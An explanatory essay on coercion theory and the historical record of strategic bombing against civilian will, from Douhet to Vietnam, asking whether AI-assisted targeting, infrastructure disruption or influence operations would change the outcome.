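# Can AI-enabled coercion break a society's will where strategic bombing failed?

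## What would it mean to break a society's will?

Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to make an opponent choose to change its behaviour, as opposed to taking what one wants by force. Since the First World War, its most conspicuous wartime form has been strategic bombing, which means attacking an enemy's cities, economy or leadership from the air rather than its forces in the field. Planners often hoped that civilians would suffer until they no longer wanted to fight and that their government would then have to make peace, but this has seldom happened. In *Bombing to Win*, Robert Pape (1996) examined the strategic air campaigns of the twentieth century up to the 1991 Gulf War and found that hurting civilians with conventional weapons rarely won concessions.

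Some officials and strategists now think that artificial intelligence could break a society's will where strategic bombing failed, by picking targets faster and more precisely, by helping attackers shut down power and water, or by persuading people directly. Whether they are right depends partly on what "breaking a society's will" means. People use the phrase for destroying an army, terrifying a city, toppling a government, and ruling a conquered population without its consent. In the strict sense, a society's will breaks when people who could still resist come to prefer giving in.

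### Force and choice

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from what he called brute force. Brute force works against an enemy's strength, and the enemy's preferences hardly matter. An army can seize a hill whether or not the defenders agree. Coercion works on the enemy's wishes through what Schelling called the power to hurt, and the expectation of further harm matters more than the harm already done. Denmark came through the Second World War almost undamaged by European standards, yet in Schelling's view the Danes submitted because of violence held in reserve. By contrast, Karl Mueller's *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military strategists, gives Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a rare case of pure destruction. Israel wanted the reactor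 gone and presumably did not expect the raid to change Iraq's mind about nuclear weapons.

Theorists disagree about where coercion ends and military victory begins. Schelling counted a victor's threats against a beaten country as coercion. Pape excludes them because a victor has already done the fighting needed to win and can then get nearly anything it demands. Under his rule, coercion succeeds only if the target concedes while it still has organised forces to resist with, so a war that ends in one side's complete defeat counts as a coercive failure even for the winner. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, rejects this distinction, arguing that military coercion is war and that Pape's successes are wars that ended short of total victory. Pape accepts part of this argument, since convincing an army that it will lose can take nearly as much fighting as beating it. But his stricter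 rule is better for testing claims about will, because it doesn't count an ordinary military victory, or an occupation that people obey at gunpoint, as a change of mind.

Coercion in Schelling's broad sense includes deterrence, which means trying to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence, which means trying to make an opponent stop or give something up. Breaking a society's will belongs to compellence, the harder of the two. Pauly (2025) reports in *The Art of Coercion* that stronger states have achieved their compellent aims only 36 percent of the time. That figure is not specific to attacks on civilians, but it is a sobering baseline for anyone who expects superior technology to be decisive.

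### Punishment, denial and decapitation

Punishment makes resistance more painful, usually by harming civilians or what they depend on. Schelling thought Germany's V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets were almost purely weapons of punishment, because their purpose was to hurt Britain rather than to weaken Allied armies.

Denial convinces the opponent that its military effort will fail, so resisting is pointless. In 1972 North Vietnam sent a large conventional army into the South. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of his theory, Pape argues that American aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together thwarted the invasion and brought Hanoi to the negotiating table, although the bombing killed fewer civilians than the failed campaign of 1965 to 1968.

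Decapitation means attacking leaders and their means of command to paralyse or replace a government. The United States spent the first month of its 2001 war in Afghanistan bombing the command sites of the Taliban's senior leaders, but failed to kill the movement's head, Mullah Omar. An attacker may want to kill particular leaders, cut them off from their troops, or weaken the police and communications that keep the regime in place, in the hope that domestic opponents will overthrow it. Only the last aim depends on what the wider society wants.

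One air strike can serve several of these purposes. Bombing an oil refinery leaves homes cold and tanks without fuel. Pape therefore sorts strategies more by how destruction is supposed to produce political change than by their targets. Mueller similarly advises planners to work out why to attack something before deciding what to attack.

### From harm to concession

For punishment, that mechanism is a four-step causal chain: harm, a wish to concede, pressure on the government, and a concession. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet described the classic version between the world wars. He predicted that bombing would terrify the cities, order and public services would collapse, and the people "would rise up and demand an end to the war".

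The chain starts with harm, which can be direct or indirect. Douhet had in mind bombing city centres. Lecturers at the US Air Corps Tactical School, the American airmen's staff college of the 1930s, preferred to destroy the systems that keep a city alive. In 1939 they applied the idea to New York, reasoning that the loss of its aqueducts, rail bridges and power stations would force millions to leave. Either way, the prospect of further harm ought to be what moves survivors, because no concession can bring back dead neighbours or ruined houses.

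Next, suffering has to make people want to concede. It could as easily make them angry at the attacker, or too exhausted for politics. To want to concede, people must connect their pain to their own side's policy and think the enemy's terms are better than continued suffering.

People then have to turn that wish into pressure on the government, through votes, protests, strikes, desertions or the threat of a coup. A government that can jail protesters is under less pressure than one facing an election. A cabinet may also give way without any pressure, to spare its people.

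Finally, the government has to concede, and it may be weighing quite different things from its citizens. Harm that changes how citizens behave can be an administrative problem to their leaders. Schelling's best illustration is London in 1940, when Winston Churchill worried that Londoners might panic under the German raids. Londoners experienced the bombs as pure violence, meant to drive them from their homes and jobs, but Churchill saw them as a source of inefficiency that spoiled transport and made people late for work. He was not going to be coerced by "a few casualties".

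Punishment works only if every step holds. An attacker who doubles the harm gains little if the population blames the attacker, or if the government can ignore the population. So any claim that a new technology makes coercion work is a claim about one or more of these steps.

### Pain that stops

Schelling argued that violence coerces only if the victim expects it and can avoid it "by accommodation", a condition that bombing campaigns easily violate. The victim must know what the coercer wants and believe that the pain will stop if he gives it. Certain death, Schelling observed, may stun a man but leaves him no choice. Even the British officers who bombed rebellious tribes in the 1920s and 1930s understood this. Lord Portal, a senior airman, told a military audience in 1937 that a tribe must have a clear alternative to being bombed and must be told in plain terms what it is.

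Pauly has built a theory on the idea that "pain sheds its coercive power when it cannot be avoided". He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable. If a state has shown it will bomb without scruple, its enemy has reason to doubt that surrender will bring safety. Several attackers with separate aims add to this doubt, because a concession to one may not satisfy another. The historian Tami Davis Biddle adds in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that a target will not concede if it has already suffered all it can. Schelling illustrated this with a hostage, who is worth something to the kidnapper only while alive.

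### Pape's formula

Pape puts the target's decision into one line:

R = B p(B) − C p(C)

- R is the value of resisting.
- B is the benefit the target hopes to keep or win by resisting, and p(B) is the probability that resisting will secure it.
- C is the cost of resisting, and p(C) is the probability of having to bear that cost.

The target concedes when R falls below zero. Mendes explains that each coercive strategy changes a different term in the formula. Punishment raises C, denial lowers p(B), and gradual escalation, which Pape calls risk, raises p(C) by inflicting some harm and threatening much more. Pape thinks attackers can rarely reduce B, because the stake is usually territory and enemy pressure does not change people's attachment to their homeland.

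Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Nobody can measure these quantities on a real scale, and only the comparisons matter.

| Situation | B | p(B) | C | p(C) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.8 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Punishment raises the cost | 100 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.8 | 60 − 56 = 4 |
| Punishment also angers people | 130 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.8 | 78 − 56 = 22 |
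| Denial alone, from the starting point | 100 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.8 | 30 − 40 = −10 |

At the start, resisting is worth 20, so the target fights on. Punishment that raises the cost from 50 to 70 lowers R to 4, and the target still resists. If the attack also makes people hate the enemy and care more about not submitting, so that B rises to 130, R becomes 22. The target is then slightly more determined than before, despite the heavy violence. Denial instead reduces the target's chance of success. Halving that chance from its starting value, with no extra suffering, lowers R to −10, and the target concedes.

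Punishment can still work under the table's arithmetic. With B at 100, any cost above 75 makes conceding the better choice, and with B at 130 the threshold rises to 97.5. Pape accepts this, and holds that nuclear weapons can almost always inflict more pain than a victim can bear. The arithmetic can't settle whether bombs, blackouts or anything AI adds to them can reach the threshold before anger raises it, which is an empirical question.

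The formula also assumes that a target that concedes loses only the stake, so it puts the dividing line between resisting and conceding at zero. Without that assumption, the formula reflects Schelling's condition. If the target in the first row expects the same punishment whether or not it gives in, conceding is worth −40 and resisting is worth 20. Raising C to 70 lowers both by 16, so the gap stays at 60. Pape addresses this problem outside the formula, arguing that a society that expects surrender to bring genocide, or terms worse than the war, will not surrender even when its military position is hopeless. The values in the formula are also beliefs inside the target's government, so a leader who wrongly thinks the war is going well has a high p(B).

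### Telling resolve from morale

Resolve is a society's willingness to keep enduring losses and hardship rather than concede. Morale is people's mood and confidence, and it can fall while resolve holds. A family that spends its nights in a shelter and expects the war to go badly, but still turns up for work each morning, has poor morale and intact resolve. A report that a bombed city is frightened or miserable is therefore evidence of low morale, but only weak evidence that its people are ready to give in.

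Resolve can't be observed directly, so analysts have to choose indicators from which to infer it, as the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer stressed in a talk summarised in SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019). In his book of the same title, quoted in a New York Journal of Books review, Kertzer complains that scholars "infer it tautologically from the outcomes" they are trying to explain. On that reasoning, the side that gave in must have lost its will and the side that held out must have kept it, which explains little because no outcome could prove it wrong.

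One better method is to survey people. Surveys measure stated attitudes fairly directly, but wartime respondents may guard their answers. Questions about weariness also don't show whether people would accept the enemy's actual demands, which is what counts.

Another way to judge a society's will is to watch behaviour such as strikes, desertion and flight. People risk or give up something when they act in these ways, so behaviour is harder to fake than opinions. According to Pape's *Hammer and Anvil*, air strikes led some 100,000 Iraqi soldiers to desert in 1991. Behaviour still needs interpreting. A family that flees across a border has shown that it is afraid, but it may go on supporting the war from abroad.

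A coercer ultimately wants a decision from the target's government, such as a ceasefire, a withdrawal or a dropped demand. In September 1943 Italy surrendered while the Allies held only a sliver of its mainland, after factions within its government had come to favour leaving the war. Pape counts that as coercion. But a government's choice is a poor guide to its society's will, because rulers can give up when the public would have fought on, or keep fighting when the public is exhausted. Mueller adds that a target may comply for reasons unrelated to the threat, or comply with some demands and not others. The most convincing evidence of broken will would be a shift in attitudes, then in behaviour that involves risk or sacrifice, and finally in the government's position, while the army could still fight.

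### Where AI is supposed to come in

Proposals for AI-enabled coercion would have AI materially help to choose targets, run attacks or produce persuasion. In AI-assisted targeting, software combines intelligence data and proposes targets for people to approve. This is meant to make harm more likely to produce a wish to concede, by aiming violence at individuals for what they have done so that each person can see a way to be safe. In infrastructure disruption, AI helps attackers get into the networks behind electricity, water or payments, which increases the harm and spreads it across a whole society without a bomber fleet. Influence operations use AI to write and tailor what a foreign public reads. They steer blame for the suffering towards the country's own leaders, which affects both the wish to concede and the pressure on the government. Only targeting that reaches the leaders themselves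 acts directly on the government's final decision.

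## What happened when bombers tried to break civilian will?

The air theorists of the 1910s to 1930s also promised that a new technology would break a society's will, and they made predictions specific enough to check. Douhet estimated in 1928 that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month, according to ACOUP's *Collections*, a military historian's blog series. He expected bombers to carry poison gas and incendiaries as well as explosives, and he assumed that defenders would hardly ever find them because the sky was so large. He considered such bombing humane because he thought a short massacre would kill fewer people than another trench war.

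Billy Mitchell, the American general who campaigned for an independent air force, thought attackers could stop a city's work by driving out its inhabitants, without flattening it, and that a few gas bombs would be enough. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, argued in 1917 that "the moral effect of bombing industrial towns" might be great even where the material effect was small, as quoted in a TED essay on bombing. He later put the moral effect at twenty times the material one, though nobody seems to know how he arrived at the ratio. Airmen also had a professional interest in such claims because, as ACOUP explains, an air arm that could win wars alone deserved its own service and budget, while one that only helped armies belonged under the army.

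Their evidence came partly from the colonies. Thomas Hippler argues in his history of bombing, reviewed in the New Statesman (2017), that British air policing of rebels in Afghanistan, Iraq and Africa became the model for the great bombing campaigns of the Second World War. The stakes in those colonial operations were often tiny, which made conceding much easier than conceding a war. In Pape's example, British aircraft bombed the Quteibi tribesmen of Aden in 1934 to make their leaders pay a fine of five hundred dollars and hand over some caravan raiders. Three tribesmen died, all while trying to take apart a dud bomb.

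### Britain in the First World War

German airships began bombing Britain in 1915, and Gotha aeroplanes joined them in 1917. Together they dropped roughly 270 tons of bombs and killed about 1,400 people. That is close to the tonnage Douhet later thought would finish a war, although the Germans took more than three years to drop it. Pape lists British withdrawal from the war as the aim of the 1917 campaign.

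The raids frightened people. Crowds packed the Underground stations, mobs smashed shops with German names, and some munitions workers stayed away after night attacks. But the public mostly demanded better defences and raids on German towns in return. The government recalled fighter squadrons from France and in April 1918 merged its two air services into the RAF. The raids did not move it towards peace. Many airmen still cited the fright as a sign of what heavier bombing would do.

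### The Blitz

The Luftwaffe, the German air force, began its 1940 campaign against Britain by attacking shipping, airfields and aircraft factories to clear the way for an invasion, not to terrorise the country into surrender. After British bombers raided Berlin, Hitler turned to sustained attacks on cities, which he called retaliation. These attacks, known as the Blitz, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. Pape treats the two phases as separate attempts at coercion, with civilians in greater danger in the second, and classifies both as failures.

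During the Blitz the Germans dropped about 40,000 tons of bombs and killed about 43,000 civilians. ACOUP calculates that this was 133 times the tonnage Douhet thought would win a war. After the worst raids on ports such as Plymouth, thousands of people walked into the countryside each evening to sleep in barns and fields. Most of them came back, and British production kept rising, though more slowly than it might have without the raids. British ministers had come closest to exploring peace terms in late May 1940, when the army was trapped at Dunkirk, more than three months before the Blitz.

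Douhet's defenders could fairly reply that neither side dropped gas, and that radar let British fighters find bombers he had expected to go undetected. Still, enough bombs fell on cities to test his belief that bombing them would make civilians demand peace.

ACOUP goes further, saying that bombing hardened the British will to resist. The evidence that the British endured the bombing is better than the evidence that it hardened their will. In 1941 and 1942 the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal studied the badly bombed cities of Hull and Birmingham for the British government and found no panic. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, drew on the same research to argue that destroying German houses would break the people's spirit.

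### Germany, 1942–45

Arthur Harris, who took over RAF Bomber Command in February 1942, wanted his government to admit that it sought "the destruction of German cities, the killing of German workers". His crews flew at night because daylight losses were too heavy, but in the dark they could rarely hit anything much smaller than a city. American crews flew by day and aimed at factories, railways and oil plants, but often missed. *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, a study of diminishing returns to the bombing, puts the RAF's tonnage on ten categories of German target at 755,531.

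The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) estimated that bombing killed 305,000 German civilians, wounded 780,000 and destroyed almost 1.9 million homes. Later historians have often put the deaths higher. Nearly five million people left home because of the raids. Germany nonetheless fought on until Allied armies had overrun it, so Pape counts the campaign as a coercive failure.

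### How the survey measured morale

In June and July 1945 a team that included psychologists and social scientists interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 German towns. Some had never been bombed, and others had been hit with almost 50,000 tons of bombs. The interviewers asked broad questions and let people tell their own stories.

The survey's designers worried that respondents would exaggerate the effect of bombing if they knew it was the subject, so they used two questionnaires. Every third respondent who had experienced bombing got one that asked about raids throughout. Everyone else, including all the people in unbombed towns, got one about the war in general, with questions on air raids only near the end. These people didn't know, when they said whether they had ever wanted to give up, that analysts would compare their answers by the weight of bombs dropped on their town.

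The designers also expected Germans to tell a conquering army that they had never been keen on the war. They put little trust in the percentages themselves and more in the differences between towns, because people in every town had similar reasons to understate their past support.

Psychologists and social scientists read 500 of the interviews in full and judged that 32 percent of Germans had high morale at the start of the war and 6 percent at the end. They most often attributed the fall to military setbacks, and next to bombing. When interviewers asked what had been hardest for civilians, 91 percent of people named bombing, as did 88 percent of those in the unbombed towns.

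The differences between towns were smaller than those figures might suggest. The table gives answers to the general questionnaire, which concealed the researchers' interest in bombing.

| Bombing of the town | Average tons dropped | Willing to accept unconditional surrender | High morale | Thought leaders wanted what was best for them | Average days off work, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% | 56% | 62% | 17 |
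| Light | 500 | 54% | 51% | 52% | 22 |
| Medium | 6,100 | 59% | 42% | 44% | 21 |
| Heavy | 30,000 | 59% | 44% | 48% | 24 |

In German towns, the first 500 tons of bombs were associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in willingness to surrender. The next 5,600 tons were associated with a rise of another 5 points, about a seventh as much per ton. The next 24,000 tons were associated with no further change, and morale was slightly better in the most heavily bombed towns than in the moderately bombed ones. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the Allies would have lowered the morale of more Germans by spreading light raids widely than by bombing a few cities heavily.

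Its analysts had two main explanations for the levelling off. The people who had suffered most tended to leave the worst-hit cities, so interviewers there met those who had stayed. The heaviest raids also made people apathetic: they stopped thinking about politics and concentrated on staying alive, which made them "more easily manipulated and controlled". The analysts looked for evidence that heavy bombing had stiffened resistance by making people hate the Allies, but found none. People tended to be angry at the Nazi leaders, who had failed to stop the bombers. In the 500 interviews, the readers found no case in which bombing had permanently raised morale, and a temporary rise in only 2 percent.

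The comparison between towns has weaknesses. People in unbombed towns took in evacuees and sat through alerts, so they had also suffered from the air war, and the table probably understates its total effect. The choice of targets biases the comparison the other way. The Allies dropped most of their bombs on big industrial cities, where many workers had disliked the Nazis long before the raids, and that may explain some of the poor morale there. The interviewers also couldn't work in the Soviet zone, so the comparison leaves out Dresden and the rest of that zone.

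Within the sample, personal loss mattered more than bomb tonnage. Among people who had been injured or had a close family member killed or injured, 61 percent said they had been willing to surrender, compared with 49 percent of people the raids had not directly harmed. Political belief mattered even more. Only 20 percent of convinced Nazis in heavily bombed towns had been willing to surrender, compared with about 65 percent of non-Nazis in unbombed towns.

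Terrified people were generally no readier to give up than calm ones. The analysts made 36 comparisons between people's emotional reactions to the raids and their feelings about the war, and found a relationship in three. This is a serious problem for Douhet's theory, which depended on fear turning into a wish for peace.

### Why depressed workers kept working

The German officials who wrote secret reports on public opinion distinguished *Stimmung*, how people felt, from *Haltung*, how they behaved. One of them wrote that conduct "is what really matters". This distinction resembles the one between morale and resolve, except that the police could enforce good conduct among people who had lost the will to fight.

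By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost. Yet according to official figures, German arms production was 25 percent higher that year than in 1943. It began to fall in August 1944, and by January 1945 it was 30 percent below its July level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed some of that decline, but not most of it, to poor morale.

Low morale reduced factory attendance. The Ford works in Cologne suffered little damage, but the city was heavily bombed, and the share of planned hours lost at the plant rose from 17.6 percent in 1942 to 28 percent in 1944. Much of the rise came from "sickness" and other absences with vague explanations. Managers often covered for absent staff because they didn't want to lose workers to jail. By comparison, absence averaged 7.4 percent in a sample of British war plants in the spring of 1941, during the Blitz.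 German workers were plainly giving less than they could have, but the survey's analysts judged that the effect on production had not been crucial to the war effort.

People turned up for work partly because they feared the police. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested roughly one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence, and more than 26,000 Germans for refusing to work. In a March 1944 report, the Security Service admitted that people were behaving well outwardly mainly because the authorities left them no room to do anything else. Many also feared what defeat would bring, especially at Russian hands.

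Workers also had ordinary reasons to keep working, such as wages, habit and relatives at the front. Bombing left people with little energy for rebellion. Members of the underground in Hanover said the raids made their work harder because everyone was busy looking after their families. The survey also relied on the dated idea that Germans were naturally obedient. British workers also kept working, with no Gestapo to fear, so police terror can't be the whole explanation.

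The closest thing to pressure on the German government came from inside the army. One associate of the officers and officials who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 thought the raids had probably strengthened some commanders' wish to be rid of him. A trade unionist in the conspiracy said planning sped up after the heavy raids on Berlin began. But the plot failed, and the war continued for almost ten more months.

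The survey's own figures cast doubt on its summary's suggestion that a better-designed campaign might have had a greater and "perhaps even crucial" effect on morale. Even in the unbombed towns, about half the people said they had been willing to surrender unconditionally. More or better-aimed bombing would have added to a majority that had no way to influence the government.

### Korea and North Vietnam

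American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities after Chinese armies entered the war in late 1950. They dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs over the whole war, more than American aircraft had dropped in the Pacific theatre of the Second World War. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead, and estimates of North Korean civilian deaths run from the hundreds of thousands to more than a million. The United States aimed at first to stop the communist advance and, once the front had settled in 1951, to get an armistice on acceptable terms.

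North Korean survivors moved homes, schools and workshops underground or into the countryside, and the regime stayed in power. Armistice talks opened in July 1951 and lasted two years, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on what to do with prisoners who refused to go home. The bombing continued until the Chinese and North Koreans signed the armistice in July 1953.

Pape counts two coercive successes in Korea, attributing the one in 1950–51 to denial and the one in 1953 to American nuclear threats. Other historians give more weight to Stalin's death in March 1953, because he had been in no hurry to end the war. On either account, it is hard to credit the conventional bombing of cities with the 1953 concession, since most of the destruction had happened long before.

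Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968, tested gradual escalation more than Douhet's single overwhelming blow. It was meant to make Hanoi end the insurgency in South Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson raised the pressure in steps and kept some of the most sensitive targets off the list, hoping that fear of worse to come would persuade Hanoi. As Pape describes it, American aircraft attacked military and industrial targets from the border zone to the outskirts of Hanoi and Haiphong. They dropped roughly 640,000 tons of bombs, and a common American estimate is that about 52,000 civilians died.

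The North Vietnamese sent children and many workers out of the cities, scattered their fuel stocks and workshops, and put large crews to work repairing roads and bridges. Hanoi kept sending men and supplies south. In January 1968 its forces and their southern allies launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on towns across South Vietnam. Johnson cut back the bombing in March and stopped it in November. By then Hanoi had agreed to talks, but it had not given up its aims in the South.

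### Counting every campaign

Five cases could mislead if someone chose them to make a point. Pape therefore gathered every strategic air campaign he could find from 1917 to 1991 in which an attacker pressed a state, or in a few cases a rebel movement, to give up something important. He left out trivial demands such as the Quteibi fine, threats too vague for the target to understand, and cases in which one side already had a monopoly of force. That left 33 campaigns. He split some of them where the danger to the target changed sharply, which gave him 40 cases.

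Pape counted a success only where the target conceded before its final defeat, and he rated each target on two scales:

- **Civilian vulnerability** measures the danger to the population. A rating of "high" means that at least 1 percent of the people might die despite the best precautions, and "very high" means at least 5 percent.
- **Military vulnerability** measures how likely the target's leaders were to expect that they would fail to take or hold the disputed territory. A rating of "high" means that even extra military measures could not assure success.

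Pape's theory predicts that conventional coercion will work when military vulnerability is high, regardless of what happens to civilians. For nuclear threats, it predicts that success depends on the danger to civilians instead. The theory correctly predicted 37 of the 40 cases. The table shows how many attempts succeeded in each group.

| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
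|---|---|---|
| **Civilian vulnerability high or very high** | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| **Civilian vulnerability medium or low** | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

In Pape's list, attackers succeeded in 82 percent of cases when the target was militarily vulnerable and in 9 percent when it was not. The danger to civilians made much less difference, with success rates of 50 percent when it was high and 33 percent when it was lower. That gap comes from four cases involving nuclear weapons, including Japan in August 1945. Without them, the success rate is 33 percent at both levels of danger. The two successes where civilians were in high danger but the target was not militarily vulnerable also involved nuclear weapons, so the list contains no case in which conventional harm to civilians won a concession from a target whose military position was still sound.

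Pape's theory correctly predicted the outcome of 37 of the 40 attempts, and he found that a coin toss would do as well less than one time in a thousand. A coin toss is easy to beat, because only 16 of the attempts succeeded and always predicting failure would have been right 24 times. The theory still did far better than that. But Pape had first worked it out from two of these cases, Japan and Vietnam, so they were not a fresh test of it.

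Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) covers cases up to 1999 and uses probit, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. It defines coercion as a threat to hurt a target unless it gives in to a demand, and counts an attempt as a success if the target gave in. According to The Dish's blog post *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), they found that 19 of 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 percent. Pauly reports the same rate for compellence by stronger states in general, so on this rough comparison, attacking from the air gave coercers no special advantage.

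Their results support Pape on the main point. Greater military vulnerability made success more likely, while greater civilian vulnerability had no measurable effect. They also found no difference in how democracies and dictatorships respond to air attack, though there should be one if concessions come from public pressure on the government. Attackers did worse when they demanded that the target replace its leaders, which is unsurprising because those leaders would have to agree to their own removal.

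### How much weight the counts can bear

Both studies rest on a small number of wars. At least a dozen of Pape's 40 cases come from the Second World War, three of them German attacks on Britain. Horowitz and Reiter studied more cases, but from much the same history. Even fewer cases bear directly on Douhet's claim. Only six targets in Pape's data suffered severe conventional punishment while their armies still had a reasonable chance of success: Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937, Britain in the Blitz, Germany up to 1944, Japan before August 1945 and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. None conceded, but six cases are too few for a precise estimate of how often punishment would work in future.

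Researchers also have to judge whether punishment or military weakness made a government give in. Pape rated military vulnerability himself, and knowing that a government gave in may incline a researcher to conclude that its army was in trouble. In May 1940, German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam, the Germans threatened Utrecht with the same, and the Dutch army surrendered within hours. This looks like the success Douhet had predicted, but German troops had also broken into the heart of the country, and Pape rates Dutch military vulnerability as very high. The surrender therefore counts as support for his theory, though punishment could also explain it. People still argue about Kosovo in 1999 for similar reasons.

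Threats that worked without any bombing are the hardest cases to count. Pape includes some, such as Germany's pressure on Britain and France over Czechoslovakia in 1938. He argues that leaving out vague threats probably makes punishment look more effective than it is, because vague threats are the least likely to succeed. But a government that quietly gives way before any public threat may not appear in the data. Governments that fear bombing most may also concede early. Those that are bombed would then be unusually stubborn, and the record would understate what the fear of bombing can achieve.

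The 1938 case suggests this matters. British planners had estimated that a German air offensive could kill 600,000 people in two months, roughly fourteen times the number who later died in the Blitz. Ministers who took such forecasts seriously agreed at Munich to let Germany take the Czech borderlands. But Britain was also short of fighters and had almost no army to send to the continent. Pape rates Britain and France as highly vulnerable on both his scales, so his data can't show how much of the concession came from fear for the cities.

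## Why did punishment usually fail, and what explains the apparent exceptions?

Most punishment campaigns met obstacles at several steps of the causal chain. People adapted, which limited the harm. Anger at the attacker, or fear of what defeat would bring, kept many from wanting to concede. Others wanted to concede, but exhaustion and the police kept them from acting. Governments with a great deal at stake could then resist the remaining pressure.

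### Harm that people can adapt to

Conventional bombs kill slowly relative to a nation's population. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape writes that states rarely lose more than 2 percent of their population in battle, and that civilian deaths are nearly always lower. He considers the bombing of Japan the most devastating campaign ever waged against civilians. His figure of 900,000 dead, at the high end of estimates, is 1.2 percent of the country's population.

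Raids spread over months give people time to protect themselves. About 8.5 million Japanese moved to the countryside, and raids on half-empty cities kill fewer people. Even after the largest raids, English workers missed only six days of work on average, and only if bombs had destroyed their homes. Economies adapt too. Mancur Olson's study of British food supplies in the Napoleonic and world wars, which Pape cites, found that Britain's ability to make up for lost imports grew faster than its dependence on them. Pape concludes that modern economies decline gradually as people find substitutes, with no breaking point at which shortages suddenly cause collapse.

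An attacker who escalates slowly makes this easier. The target may also attribute the attacker's restraint to domestic politics and decide that the worst will never come. It is often right. The United States bombed Libya only once in 1986, and Pape thinks neither the American public nor the European allies would have supported a longer campaign.

Adaptation needs time and substitutes. Japan depended on imported oil, rubber and bauxite, the ore for aluminium, and had almost exhausted its stocks before the heaviest bombing began. Factories that had not been bombed stood idle for lack of materials.

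### Anger at the attacker

Light bombing tends to make people want revenge. According to wartime surveys that Pape cites, British civilians who had escaped the heavy raids were more likely to want Berlin bombed than those who had lived through them. Nationalism adds to the anger, because conceding can mean letting foreigners rule one's homeland. After Japan surrendered, American interviewers asked Japanese civilians how they had felt about Americans during the war. Forty percent spoke of hatred, 11 percent said they had felt no ill will, and a quarter gave no answer. Hatred was probably more common, since respondents were speaking to people from the country occupying Japan.

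Germany fits this explanation less well. The American bombing survey found that many Germans blamed the Nazi leaders for failing to stop the raids. Pape replies that many people who didn't blame the Allies for the bombing were extremely hostile to them elsewhere in the same interviews. His point about loyalty is fair, but it doesn't show that bombing made anyone more determined.

### The rally effect is not a law

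Governments under attack often benefit from a rally effect, a temporary rise in public support. This does not always happen, so it cannot by itself explain why punishment fails. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi 2022, published in a journal in 2024) used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to study 46 militarised disputes between states as natural experiments. Each dispute began while a survey was under way and did not affect when people were interviewed, so a change in opinion between earlier and later interviews is likely to be its effect. On average, the disputes reduced approval of national leaders, though by less in some circumstances.

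This result needs careful interpretation because researchers count threats and shows of force as militarised disputes, and most such disputes kill few people or none. An encyclopedia article, *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, concludes that leaders can expect a large rally only from the most spectacular crises, such as full-scale war, which is what a bombed society faces. Singh and Tir's *Partisanship, Militarized International Conflict, and Electoral Support for the Incumbent* studied 97 elections in 42 countries between 1996 and 2011. It found that conflict influenced votes, but that the effect depended on the voter's party loyalty, whether the country had started the dispute, and how hostile the dispute became.

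Even a large war doesn't guarantee that the public in the country that starts it will rally behind it. Cassier's *The myth of rally round the flag* reports a poll taken nearly three months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, in which 90 percent of Democrats disapproved of the campaign and 73 percent of Republicans supported it.

It follows that some governments lose popularity when attacked, but punishment has usually failed against them too. This is partly because citizens may turn against a leader for fighting badly and still reject the enemy's terms.

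### From resentment to pressure

Pape argues from research on popular unrest that poverty and hardship frustrate people, but that they attack a government together only when they doubt the moral worth of the whole political system, whereas Douhet assumed that miserable people would rise up. Heavy bombing also leaves people little time for politics. The American survey of Japan found people "more and more obsessed with finding individual solutions" to their own urgent problems. Absenteeism in Japanese industry was about 8 percent between January and August 1945, roughly the American rate.

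Bombing can also make people depend more on the state they are supposed to overthrow. In Germany the Nazi welfare organisation fed and rehoused people after raids, and gave some of them furniture taken from deported Jews. People who need ration cards and beds from the authorities have good reason to avoid antagonising them.

Those who did want to protest faced the police. Japan's military police grew from 1,400 men in 1937 to 24,000 in 1945. The authorities prosecuted only 325 people for antiwar statements in 1945, twice as many as the year before. These figures don't show whether prosecutions were rare because few people wanted to dissent or because dissent had become too dangerous.

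Pape argues that civilians endanger a wartime government only after its army has broken. About 1.5 million Russian soldiers had deserted by 1916, and deserters crowded the cities when revolution came in 1917. In Germany in 1918, after the army's last offensive had failed, sailors at Kiel mutinied rather than make a hopeless raid on England. Iraqis rebelled in 1991 after their army was routed in Kuwait. Hunger probably mattered more in Russia and Germany than Pape allows. The Petrograd uprising began with protests over bread, and German civilians had spent years short of food under the British blockade. But when huge numbers of German workers struck for peace in January 1918, the army was still intact and the government ignored their main demand.

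### Why governments hold out

A government that is fighting for something vital can accept enormous losses. Communist forces in Vietnam reportedly lost 851,000 dead between 1964 and 1972, while American raids on the North in 1972 killed an estimated 13,000 people. Leaders who had accepted the military losses were unlikely to give up their cause because of the bombing deaths. Concessions also become harder as a war goes on, because leaders don't want the sacrifices already made to have been wasted, and colleagues who suggest talks can look like traitors.

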